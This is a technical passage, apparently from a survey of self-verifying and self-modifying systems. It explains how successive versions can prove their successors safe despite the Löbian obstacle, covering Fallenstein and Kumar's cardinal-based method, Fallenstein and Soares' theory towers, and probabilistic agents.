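Fallenstein and Kumar explain why this matters using the example of an operating system that must never overwrite a certain file but can install new versions of itself. A simple design requires a proof that each update is safe until the next update, and doesn't let any update change the proof checker. Its developers have to establish only once that the checker and its logic are sound. But if updates may also change the checker, each proof has to cover everything that later versions might install, and every version then needs its own reflection principle.

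Fallenstein and Soares describe a simple but limited way to provide one. L₀ is standard set theory, L₁ is L₀ plus the axiom that whatever L₀ proves is true, L₂ extends L₁ in the same way, and so on. A parent using L₇ can approve a successor using L₆, which can approve one using L₅. After seven rewrites, the system reaches L₀ and can't justify another rewrite this way.

Fallenstein and Kumar's method doesn't run out, because it also counts how many updates remain. Let Safe(t, v) mean that version v and any later versions behave safely for the next t updates. Let A(t) be the assumption that there are t strongly inaccessible cardinals, each larger than the one before. To install v, the current version requires a proof that

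for every t, if A(t), then Safe(t, v)

Fallenstein and Kumar show in HOL4 that if this proof exists, then

for every t, if A(t + 1), then Safe(t, v)

The current version therefore needs one more cardinal than v does. But it also has one more update ahead of it, namely the installation of v. For the current version to be safe for t + 1 updates, every v that it might install must be safe for t updates, and A(t + 1) is enough to show this. With a separate proof that the current version is safe before any update, it follows that

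for every t, if A(t), then Safe(t, current version)

The current version imposes this same condition on v, so a successor can use the same argument and requirement, no matter how many updates came before it.

To conclude that the operating system stays safe for any number of updates, its developers must assume A(t) for every t. Fallenstein and Kumar justify this with a *Mahlo cardinal*, a much stronger assumption than a single inaccessible cardinal. They implemented the method for proving these theorems but left its use in a real self-modifying system to future work. For a chain of compilers, Chlipala's fixed system seems better because it lets the checker change without these extra assumptions.

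Fallenstein and Kumar's approach could be more useful than Milawa's if a successor needed a stronger logic. Milawa would reject a checker with a new axiom, even a true one, if the original checker couldn't prove that axiom. Fallenstein and Kumar suggest a version of HOL that would require a new checker to accept only true statements, whether or not the old checker could prove them.

Another approach limits the kind of statement for which a theory must prove its successor reliable. Fallenstein and Soares report that there is an infinite sequence of sound theories in which each can prove the next one reliable for statements of the form "for every time t, a condition holds", where a program can decide the condition for each particular t. An example is "for every time t, the AI does not destroy the world up to t". An agent can then justify any number of rewrites. Many safety properties have this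 form, but "somebody will eventually press the button" doesn't, because no finite period of waiting can show it to be false.

In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) consider agents that choose actions by expected utility instead of by proving that the actions meet a standard. They credit Stuart Armstrong with the observation that the Löbian obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, and they sketch conditions under which such agents keep their properties over time. But Fallenstein and Soares mention an earlier system that used probabilities to avoid the Löbian obstacle and still ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.
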